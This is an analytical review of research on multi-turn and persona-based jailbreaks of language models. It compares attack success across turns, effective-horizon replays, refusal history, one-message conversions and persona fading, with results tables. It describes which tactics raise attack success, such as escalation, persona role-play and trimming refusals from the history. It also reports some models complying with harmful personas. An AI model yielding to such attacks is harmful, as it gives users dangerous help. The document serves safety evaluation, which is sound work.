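| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
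| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 32 percentage points for GPT models, comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on illegal activities. Across all five GPT models, the average rise on illegal activities was 19 points. With the two kinds of request weighted equally, the rises range from 1 point for GPT-5 mini to 21 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3 Haiku barely changed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to jailbreak.

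For illegal activities, this is good evidence of compounding in the strict sense. The last message repeated the professional reason for asking, so GPT-4o mini saw that reason in both conditions. Something in the four earlier turns still made it far more likely to answer.

The offensive-content scripts are closer to a persona jailbreak, because the model had to write the article in the first person, as someone who holds the view. With the conversation history, three GPT models complied more often and two complied less often, by 8 and 11 points. The average across the five rose by about 1 point. Starting rates above 70% left limited room for a rise, but they can't explain the falls. The scoring was also crude, because the judge was told to count anything formatted as an article as a success, even if it included disclaimers or was presented as fiction.

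While choosing their scripts, Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed that mentioning the sensitive topic more often led to more refusals. If repeated exposure alone made a model more compliant, refusals should have fallen. The earlier turns may work by making the user look like a genuine researcher, rather than by getting the model used to the subject or committing it to helping. Four turns of unrelated small talk would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include them. It also tested only one length of history, so it can't show whether eight turns would have a stronger effect than four.

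### Short attacks against long ones

Other studies compare whole attacks of different lengths. *MultiBreak* contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. Its most striking result comes from the categories of request where single-turn prompts did worst. In one of these, the success rate was 44.8 points higher with six-turn conversations than with single-turn prompts. But choosing categories this way makes a large gap likely, because some of the low single-turn scores will reflect bad luck or a weak set of prompts. The comparison also favours longer attacks because the benchmark kept only multi-turn prompts that had already worked against several open models.

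A smaller test in the same paper started from 50 new harmful requests and compared the original single messages with longer conversations on the same subjects:

| Target model | One turn | Two to six turns | Seven to ten turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Every model did worse against the longer attacks than against a single message, but the attacks' success rate rose only slightly beyond six turns, and on Llama it fell. The longer versions also use different wording from the originals. These results support compounding only in the loose sense that attacks with more turns succeed on more requests.

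In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 larger, closed commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. They tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product might have. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection and testing.

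| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

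Single-turn and multi-turn tests rank models differently. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look about equally safe on single-turn tests, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4.

It is much less clear how much the turns themselves contributed, because each model's single-turn and multi-turn scores come from different sets of prompts. If the gap between the scores measured the effect of conversation history, history would have made Amazon's Nova Lite 35 points safer. More likely, the single-turn set happened to contain prompts that worked especially well on Amazon's models. The same problem applies to the rises, which also include the benefit of adapting to replies. Conley and Chang present their results as comparisons, not as evidence of causes. The results fit the claim that cumulative success rises for most models, but they don't establish compounding in the strict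 sense.

Of their five types of multi-turn attack, role-play and persona adoption had the highest success rate across all the models, at 29.89%. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, had the lowest, at 20.04%. Personas can therefore be effective in long conversations, and in these tests they worked better than gradual escalation, the mechanism this view relies on most. The results don't show whether the personas succeeded early or late. If most succeeded on the first or second turn, the high rate would not be evidence about the effect of accumulated history. Success also depended far more on the model than on the strategy. For each type of attack, the success rates of the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

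Results from Chen and colleagues also complicate this view. They removed parts of their own four-turn attack on one model, GLM-4.7. Without a persistent role and setting, the attack's cumulative success rate fell from 75.0% to 68.8%, a difference of only about five of the 80 test requests. When they instead removed the techniques that made requests concrete and easy to act on, it fell from 75.0% to 56.2%.

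### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

Some support for this view comes from outside jailbreak research. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a ten-round debate on the issue with another model. The questions covered moral dilemmas and whether to answer borderline safety queries. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used a specific persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its position in up to 72.7% of cases.

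The models had no assigned persona, and the experiment measured opinions and choices instead of harmful content. It uses the design needed to test strict compounding, but applies it to beliefs. It also indirectly supports the idea that a model can become more firmly a character, because it shows that the views a model expresses can change during a conversation, and a persona would need at least that much flexibility to take hold.

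A model that changes its position isn't necessarily weakening, though. The other model was giving arguments, and a good assistant should respond to good arguments. Reading tests by Geng and colleagues suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of policy questions after reading long political texts, with nobody trying to persuade it. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question didn't consistently reduce the shifts, so the text's general slant may matter as well as its specific claims. A long in-character conversation could have a similar influence without containing any argument for answering a harmful request.

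In persuasion conversations of two to ten rounds with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, but their choices of action, such as which software tool to use for a task, kept changing as the rounds went on. If complying with a harmful request is more like choosing an action than stating an opinion, a model could keep growing more willing to comply after its answers about its own values have stopped changing.

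## The view that extra turns mainly give the attacker more attempts

On this view, a persona jailbreak that works on the tenth turn would usually have worked on the first if the attacker had known what to write. The earlier turns help the attacker find the right message rather than making the model more likely to comply with a given message.

Suppose a customer asks the restaurant's pirate for the chowder recipe and he refuses. She asks for just the spices and he refuses again. Then she asks what she would need to buy to make the soup at home, and he lists everything. She may have just needed three tries to find a question that works, rather than having worn him down. If so, another customer who opened with the shopping question would get the recipe straight away.

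Extra attempts raise the attacker's cumulative chance of success, and each refusal offers a clue about what to change. These advantages would exist even if the conversation history had no effect on the model. The same attack can also benefit from both extra attempts and the history's effect on the model. Reddy and colleagues attribute AutoAdv's gains over five turns partly to the attacker's use of feedback and partly to weakening defences.

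If this view is right, researchers who test the message that finally succeeded in a new chat, without most of the conversation that led to it, should find that it still succeeds.

### How much attacks depend on search

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern on three other models as on GPT-4o. With the restricted budget, the success rates of Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell by 12 to 36 percentage points across the four models, while those of Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door changed by less than 8. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. So a large part of some attacks' success comes from abandoning bad conversations and starting again, but gradual escalation works about as well on a small budget as on a large one, although even the small budget allowed far more than one attempt.

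An attacker doesn't need to learn from replies during the conversation. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that writes all its messages before the conversation starts. It succeeded on an average of 80.1% of AdvBench requests across three models, well ahead of the earlier attacks in their comparison. They argue that reading replies can hurt an attack, because an evasive answer may lead the attacker towards a harmless version of the question.

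SEMA's attacker still learned from refusals, but it did so during training, when it wrote many series of messages and received a score for the final reply to each. This fits the idea that good wording matters more than a long exchange. However, a fixed series of messages also builds up a conversation history, and the 80.1% figure doesn't show how often the last message would have worked alone.

### The effective horizon

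Wei and colleagues tested the prediction more directly, by replaying only the later messages of finished attacks in new chats. The effective horizon is the smallest number of most recent attacker messages that reproduces the result of the whole sequence. If v is the judge's score for the original attack and v(k) is the score from sending only the last k messages, then

H = the smallest k for which v(k) ≥ v − ε

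where ε is a small tolerance. Dividing H by the number of messages in the attack gives a ratio that allows comparisons between attacks of different lengths. A ratio of 1 means that the attack needed every message. If the last message is enough by itself, the ratio is 0.5 for a two-turn attack and 0.2 for a five-turn attack.

In one five-turn example, the attacker wanted demeaning remarks about poorer people. The judge scored the five replies 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 counts as success. The last message scored 4 when sent alone. The last two messages together scored 5, so the effective horizon was two of the five turns, a ratio of 0.4.

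Wei and colleagues measured successful attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B, and by TROJail, an attacker model that learns through trial and error, on Llama 3.1 8B. For two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if the last message was enough on its own and 1 if it wasn't, so the last message must have been enough in about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail ones. For longer attacks, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. Few of X-Teaming's first 200 requests led to a successful five-turn attack, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,500 requests. The 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51.

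Roughly half the attacker's messages in a completed attack were therefore unnecessary. This supports the view that late messages contribute most to an attack's success, but the ratio of 0.51 is well above the 0.2 that would result if a five-turn attack needed only its last message. On average, a five-turn attack needed its last two or three. The model also wrote new replies to those messages, so even a shortened attack rebuilt some conversation history before the final request.

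Longer attacks needed more history, although their lower ratio can give the opposite impression. X-Teaming's two-turn attacks needed about 1.5 messages on average, and its five-turn attacks needed about 2.6. The ratio fell because the total number of messages grew faster than the number needed.

### Lucky reruns and discarded turns

Chance affects these measurements because a model can answer the same messages differently each time. The effective horizon is the length of the shortest version that succeeds, so one lucky rerun of a short version is enough to lower it. Suppose an attack succeeds reliably only with its last four messages, but each of the three shorter versions has a 20% chance of reproducing the score anyway. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so about half of such attacks would have a measured horizon of three messages or fewer.

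The same average could arise if the amount of history made no difference. If every version of a five-turn attack, including the full one, had a 20% chance of reproducing the score, the average ratio would be 0.51 among attacks with a measurable horizon. About a third of attacks would have no successful version, so their horizon would be undefined. Wei and colleagues don't say how often the horizon was undefined in their data. They acknowledge that repeated reruns could make the estimates more robust, but they don't report any. We therefore can't infer from the 0.51 average how much history a typical attack needs. Researchers would have to run each version many times and compare success rates to find out.

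The early turns may still have helped the attacker find the later messages, and Wei and colleagues' work on training attackers suggests that they did. When the researchers gave an attacker no credit for messages before the effective horizon, it did worse on four of nine tests than when every message received full credit. Giving those messages reduced credit improved its results on all nine. (They also found that a defence could learn from rewards over a short window, but it still read the full conversation.)

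The search explanation would predict this, since the customer may need two refusals to think of the shopping question but doesn't need to repeat them once she has it.

### Refusals left in the history

Some early turns may reduce the attacker's chance of success. Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns, continuing from either the full conversation or a shortened one. Averaged over six models, X-Teaming's success rate rose by 17.4 points with the shortened history and 8.8 points with the full one. For ActorBreaker, the gains were 19.2 and 14.2 points.

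Failed conversations often contain refusals, and a model that has just refused may be more likely to refuse again. But removing only the turns after the attack's best reply raised X-Teaming's gain from 8.8 to only 10.5 points and didn't change ActorBreaker's average gain. Most of the benefit came from deleting earlier messages. The results don't separate refusals in the removed turns from merely unhelpful answers, so they are weak evidence about refusals.

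Extra attempts could explain part of ActorBreaker's improvement with a shortened history. Finding a suitable shortened history took additional calls to the target model, raising the average from 6.13 to 8.56 per request. X-Teaming made slightly fewer calls with the shortened history, so extra attempts can't explain its improvement.

These results fit neither view well. A longer history made the attacks weaker, so manipulation doesn't always build up. But deleting the history helped the attacks, which suggests that it does affect the model.

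Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of an earlier refusal by varying what came before each of 60 questions. The questions asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, which models sometimes decline to give. Nine commercial models received each question in four conditions: alone, after a harmless question on the same topic, after an extreme request on another topic, and after a more extreme version of the same question. The models refused nearly all the extreme requests.

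The table shows how often four of the models answered:

| Model | Question alone | After a harmless question | After a more extreme version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

A refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance on five of the nine models but raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. So the effect of leaving a refusal in the history depends on the model and on how the next request relates to the refused one. The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, which is evidence against the idea that a friendly exchange is enough to make a model more likely to comply.

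These requests asked for opinions and used no persona, and most had no serious potential for harm. Jordan also tested requests from standard benchmarks that each model had sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more likely to comply with them after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely to comply.

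Jordan cites a much larger gap from Singhania and colleagues (2025), who found that attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. That comparison didn't control which conversations began with a refusal. Harder requests are more likely to be refused at the start and also more likely to fail later, so the refusal itself may have caused only part of the difference.

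### Removing one turn at a time

Wei and colleagues deleted messages only from the beginning of an attack. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed single turns, including the model's reply, from anywhere before the final message. The model then answered the same final message again.

Removing a turn from a successful attack stopped the jailbreak 47.1% of the time, while removing one from a failed attack made it succeed 5.9% of the time. A single bad turn was therefore rarely the only reason an attack failed, although removing one refusal from a conversation with several would still leave the others in place.

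The split in successful attacks looks similar to the effective-horizon result, but chance can distort it. If a model that complied with the final message would refuse it 30% of the time on a second try with the whole history still in place, then deleting one turn at a time would make about 30% of turns look essential even if none of them mattered. This method can also make useful turns look redundant. If two turns both establish that the user is a researcher, the attack may need at least one of them but still succeed when only one is removed.

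He and colleagues also found that successful attacks usually opened with harmless messages and became more harmful later, while failed attacks often asked for too much too soon or stayed harmless until the end. They conclude that the same message can fail early in a conversation and work later, which contradicts the claim that a winning message would usually have worked on turn one. But their evidence on timing compares different attacks, and the failed ones may have involved harder requests. Attacks could recover from an early refusal on Qwen2.5 7B but rarely did on gpt-oss-20b.

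The experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo is stronger evidence that timing matters, because the final message was the same with and without the earlier turns. Anyone who thinks extra turns mainly provide more attempts has to treat the large rises for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on illegal activities as exceptions. There are some grounds for this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku barely changed.

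### Turning a conversation into one message

If the questions matter more than the exchange, asking them all at once should also work. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by professional testers. They used fixed rules to combine the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The single prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. On one model, their success rate was 17.5 percentage points higher than that of the original conversations.

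This is good evidence that an attack can work without the back-and-forth once someone has found the questions. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains safety filters on conversations shortened in the same way.

The claim that single prompts work better than conversations is less well supported. Ha and colleagues converted each conversation into three single-prompt formats, and their combined score counts only the most harmful of the three replies, so the single-prompt version gets three attempts and the original conversation gets one. If each format had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Ha and colleagues also ran the experiment only once on each model.

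The conversion also doesn't remove all build-up. The model can no longer decline between turns, but it still answers the questions in order, so it has written several answers by the time it reaches the last one. The single prompts could therefore work partly because earlier answers make later ones more likely, within one reply instead of across several.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using attacks that include a persona. It presents the same setup, role and final request either as one long user message or as a simulated conversation with invented assistant replies. The paper argues that the conversation puts more pressure on the model, because the model appears to have already accepted the role and would have to contradict itself to refuse. If that is right, putting a persona jailbreak into one message weakens it, even when the message keeps all the attacker's content.

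### Successes on the first message

The timing of successes offers another test. If a jailbreak needs time to build, few attacks should work on the first message. In *PsychJail*, most did. The table shows cumulative success on 543 harmful requests:

| Target model | After one turn | After two turns | After three turns | After five turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
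| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |

Between 67% and 84% of all successes came on the first turn, depending on the model. The second turn added between 11 and 28 percentage points, and the last two turns together added less than one. Selection could explain the small gains in the last two turns, so they don't show that a longer history had stopped helping.

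The reward for early success also explains some of this pattern. By the end of training, the attacker's average first success came roughly one to three turns earlier, as we would expect if the extra messages had mainly been making up for poor wording. Removing the reward delayed the attacks and lowered the average success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 93.0% to 90.4%.

So a skilled attacker often doesn't need a long conversation, at least against these four small open models. But a different attacker could still benefit from one, and *PsychJail* did not test whether the same final message would work better after a longer history.

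### Whether the results apply to personas

None of these experiments isolates persona jailbreaks. *PsychJail* studies persuasion techniques, and the attacks that Wei's and He's groups analysed could use many kinds of framing. In Wei's five-turn example, a fictional character appears only in the last message, so none of the deleted turns contained role-play.

In a typical persona jailbreak, the user describes the character at the start, so deleting the earliest message would delete the persona. If the remaining messages then failed, the attack would have a long effective horizon, but only because the description was missing. To measure the effect of, say, nine turns of sea stories on a pirate persona, the replay would have to keep the description of the pirate and delete only the stories.

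Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that the dialogue history itself moves a model towards compliance, and that refusals left in the history make further refusals more likely. Their attack repeats the role in every message, but it also rewrites its questions in response to the model's answers and tries again when an answer is less harmful than the last. Its overall success rate therefore includes the benefit of searching for better wording as well as any effect of the role or the history.

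## The view that an assigned persona fades as the conversation grows

A persona could be strongest just after someone assigns it. Each later exchange adds text that has little to do with the assignment, and the model's replies may become more like what it would write without a persona. If a persona jailbreak works by getting the model to speak as someone other than its usual assistant, it should gradually stop working as the persona fades. The restaurant's pirate might give away half the chowder recipe in his first answer, then sound like an ordinary chatbot by the fiftieth and decline to share the rest.

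Some papers call this fading "persona drift". Others use the term for the opposite movement, in which a model with no assigned persona drifts away from its default assistant character. Lu and colleagues observed this second kind of drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

Refusals may not return as the persona weakens, so a test of this view has to measure both the persona's strength and refusals over the course of the same conversation.

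### The same questions after ten lengths of history

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran the most thorough test of this kind. They gave seven models eight fictional personas, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. A system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role even if the user asked whether it was an AI. Each model also ran without a persona as a baseline. Six were small and large versions of the open models Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and the seventh was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

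Each conversation lasted 102 turns, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about things like childhood memories and favourite books. In the other half, the user brought ordinary questions and tasks taken from real chats, such as a request for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, and each model wrote its own replies. They ran every conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time, for a total of 36 conversations per model.

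They then cut each conversation at ten points, from no history through 11, 22 and 34 turns to the full 102. After each cut they asked the same test questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation so one answer couldn't affect the next. Only the history changed between tests, but they didn't compare it with a history of meaningless text. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison in a similar test on long coding sessions. Models there moved away from their default assistant character early instead of gradually, so the content of a history can matter apart from its length.

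Luz de Araujo's group measured how well the models kept up the character in several ways. A judge model rated each reply in the conversation for knowledge of the character's life, for style, and for not mentioning being an AI. The test questions included a personality questionnaire and questions about the character's past and expertise. Other questions tested how well the models followed general instructions and whether they refused unsafe requests. The table shows how the persona-assigned models changed:

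| Measure | After talk about the character | After ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying in character during the conversation | Worse than at the start only in the last turns | Worse from about turn 7 onwards |
| Answers about the character's past and expertise | Worse at every later length | Worse at every later length |
| Similarity to the baseline's personality | Rose | Rose more |
| Answers to general instructions | Improved to the baseline's level | Improved, then partly fell back |
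| Refusal of unsafe requests | Higher at every later length | Higher at every later length, but by less in long conversations |
| Refusal of safe requests | Rose | Fell |

The personas clearly faded, and they faded faster in conversations where the user wanted help with tasks. Even the longest conversations fitted within each model's maximum input, so the fading didn't come from exceeding that limit. The difference between the two kinds of conversation remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared histories with the same number of tokens, so length didn't cause it.

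The models drifted back towards their default behaviour. The researchers used a program to find word patterns that distinguished persona replies from baseline ones. For Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, one pattern was his name together with "fights", while the baseline's patterns included "As an AI". Over the conversation, the persona patterns became rarer and the baseline patterns more common. After the full history of 102 turns, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than with no history (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%), so the personas had weakened but had not disappeared.

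Larger models kept their personas better. The researchers grouped the models by size into smaller open models, larger open models, and Gemini. Each step up in size reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points. Personas faded even in the largest models, but fading would weaken a persona jailbreak on a strong model less than tests on small models might suggest.

### What happened to refusals

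The unsafe requests came from XSTest, a set of 450 questions that pairs unsafe questions with similar-sounding harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python script. With no conversation history, the persona-assigned models answered more of the unsafe questions than the baseline did, and they also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversation grew, they refused more of the unsafe questions, until they refused as many as the baseline did and sometimes more.

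The model became less likely to answer identically worded unsafe questions after writing up to 102 replies in character. This is good evidence against the idea that time spent in a role is enough to weaken refusals.

The paper plots the refusal rates without listing them, so its clearest figures concern model size. The rise in unsafe refusals between the first and last tests was 8.75 percentage points smaller with each step up in size (95% confidence interval 3.93 to 13.57). Unless the larger models became less likely to refuse, the rate for the smallest ones must have risen by about nine points or more. The larger models also had less to recover, because a persona's effect on unsafe refusals, compared with the baseline, shrank by 5.1 points with each step up in size.

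However, fading doesn't explain the whole pattern. The personas faded more during ordinary tasks, so refusals of unsafe questions should have risen more there, but in the longer conversations they rose more after talk about the character. Needless refusals also rose after talk about the character. Fading should have reduced them, as it did after ordinary tasks, because the personas began with more of them than the baseline.

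A model may refuse a question because it has dropped its persona or because refusing suits the persona. After 102 turns of interview questions, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, was asked what kind of drug crack is. It declined and described itself as a safe and helpful AI assistant. After 102 turns of ordinary tasks, the same model answered the question. The factual question may have stood out more after a hundred personal questions than after a hundred requests for information, but the experiment didn't test this. Gemini, playing the sharp-tongued teenager Juno MacGuff, stayed in character while refusing to give Minnie Mouse's home address.

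The scoring may also exaggerate the change in safety. The judge counted a reply as a refusal only if it openly declined, and counted an evasive joke in a character's voice as an answer. In one case, Gemma 3 4B, playing Michael Scott, took a question about attacking a politician to mean exposing the politician's failings. That reply gave no harmful help, but it counted against the persona. If the character fades and the model declines openly instead, the refusal rate rises although the reply is no safer. The judge itself applied the rule reliably, agreeing with a human reviewer on 98% of 50 sampled replies. (For general instructions it agreed only 58% of the time, so the improvement there is less certain.)

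### From harmless interviews to jailbreaks

These histories contained no harmful answers. The user asked about hobbies or holidays and never pressed the model to break a rule. The experiment can therefore test the effect of length and role-play, but not whether earlier unsafe answers make further ones more likely. Someone who thinks that history strengthens a jailbreak may be more interested in the effect of those earlier answers. Testing that would require a third kind of conversation, of the same length, in which the character had answered unsafe questions.

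The test question also arrived without warning, whereas an attacker would usually lead up to it.

The personas also differ from those in most jailbreaks. They came from a system prompt, which models learn to treat as the developer's instructions. An attacker usually has to describe the character in an ordinary message. None of the eight descriptions told the model to ignore its rules or gave the character a reason to want the requested information, as the prompts from Shah's group did. A persona written for a jailbreak might lose its style just as quickly but keep its effect on refusals.

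Finally, many of the unsafe questions were mild, such as what kind of drug crack is, which can be looked up in an encyclopedia. Small changes in tone may affect whether a model answers a question like that, but they might have little effect on a request for detailed instructions that the model refuses firmly. The results are therefore most relevant to borderline requests, and they don't show how a long role-play affects a model's responses to serious ones.

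### Why a persona might lose influence

The usual explanation is that the system prompt has less and less influence as other text accumulates after it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, after making pairs of chatbots with different system prompts talk to each other. One might be told to sound joyful, for example, and the other to always reply in French. Short programs checked whether each chatbot was still following its instructions. Over eight turns, Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's.

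A model can also lose a persona by picking up the manner of whoever it is talking to. Luz de Araujo's group avoided this by using fixed user messages that showed no persona. In a jailbreak, the effect might help the attacker. If the model is playing a pirate, for example, a user who keeps talking like one gives it more pirate talk to imitate.

To see why a system prompt might lose influence, Li and colleagues looked at attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The weights add up to 1. At step t, the share that goes to the system prompt is

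π(t) = the sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens

If a model weighted all tokens equally, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 2% in a 10,000-token one. In Llama 2 7B, the system prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Dilution by length alone would have lowered the share steadily within replies as well. The published example covers 12 conversations and one attention head, which is one of many parts of the model that each calculate their own weights.

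Li and colleagues note that this shows only that attention and obedience fall together. They then increased the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%. This helped Llama 2 70B keep following its instructions but lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The result shows that more attention can strengthen an instruction, but it would probably do so whatever had weakened the instruction.

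Later work by Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, extended the idea, finding that several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) also extended it, and attributes the decline to the model's own long replies, which leave an early instruction "buried". In its example, the user asks the model to begin every reply with the letter "r", and it does so on turn one but not on turn four. A version that keeps important instructions separate from the rest of the conversation also fails on turn four but succeeds again on turn ten.

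The other possible explanation is that instructions compete with the text around them. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave models the Stroop task, in which a person names the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells. Models failed as the list of words grew. Patel and colleagues conclude that models lack people's ability to concentrate on a task when other information conflicts with it. This fits the finding that personas fade faster during ordinary tasks, where each request prompts the model to answer as a normal assistant, a difference that conversation length alone can't explain.

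### When the persona disappears from the prompt

A software fault allowed a more direct test of the system prompt's role. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied "Paul", a personal assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received automatic check-in messages. One day the assistant began to talk about Paul as someone else. The software had stopped sending the persona after the first turn, though the earlier conversation was still there. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that repeated check-ins had weakened the persona.

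When he sent the persona with every request, the assistant stayed Paul in all 46 tests. When he sent it only at the start, 37 of 40 conversations went wrong, and in 31 of them the assistant treated Paul as another person. Increasing the number of check-ins from one to 15 made no difference to how often this happened, so the persona had disappeared abruptly rather than faded. But 15 short check-ins add little text, so this result doesn't contradict fading over a hundred turns.

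The conversation history could also keep the persona going for a while. When the last exchange before the persona went missing was a rich conversation with a person rather than a check-in, the assistant didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 tests. A jailbreak persona could similarly persist if a chat app deleted the message that introduced it but kept the character's replies. However, Fraile Navarro tested only one turn after the persona went missing, and the persona was harmless.

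### Sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns

Personas don't fade equally on every model. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, gave three models a sarcastic persona that mocked the user and a cold persona that showed no empathy. They ran 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each, and a judge model scored all 90,000 replies, including those from each model without a persona. The table shows how far each persona was from the model's default style, in points on a seven-point scale:

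| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

The sarcastic persona moved more than halfway back to the default on DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed on Gemini. The cold persona faded on all three models, though on DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini it faded less than the sarcastic one. Both personas faded more in 100-turn conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in equally long ones about entertainment. Reani and colleagues think that training pulls models back towards a polite and supportive manner, especially on sensitive subjects. If so, a persona may fade fastest where it conflicts most with the model's training, which would be good for safety.

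Two details of the method make the amount of fading uncertain. The software kept only a moving window of recent messages, so the text after the system prompt may have stopped growing well before turn 100. The judge was also given sample ratings from the same persona and stage of the conversation. If the sample replies from late turns were milder, they could have led it to rate later replies as milder. The samples can't be the whole explanation, because the judge used the same ones for Gemini and its sarcasm scores changed little.

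The researchers tested a deliberately harmful persona separately, with one user message and 100 attempts per model. DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt or returned an error, GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the persona every time, and Gemini complied every time. Gemini was also the best at maintaining the sarcastic persona. Three models are too few to show a link, but if models that adopt harmful personas more readily also maintain personas better, fading would offer the least protection on those models. Nobody tested the harmful persona over a long conversation, so it might still fade on Gemini.

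### Reminding a model of its role

If a persona fades because its description has lost influence, repeating the description should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), using 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The student and the friend each wrote 14 messages. After every four messages, four judge models rated how many symptoms the student had shown, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 54.

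Some conversations included a two-sentence reminder to stay in the role, and others repeated the full description of the student. The researchers inserted these either at three fixed places in the conversation or whenever the score had moved by more than about four points. In another group, a separate model compared the student's early and recent behaviour and wrote specific instructions for correcting the change. Each intervention was visible to the model for only one reply.

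| Intervention | First score | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
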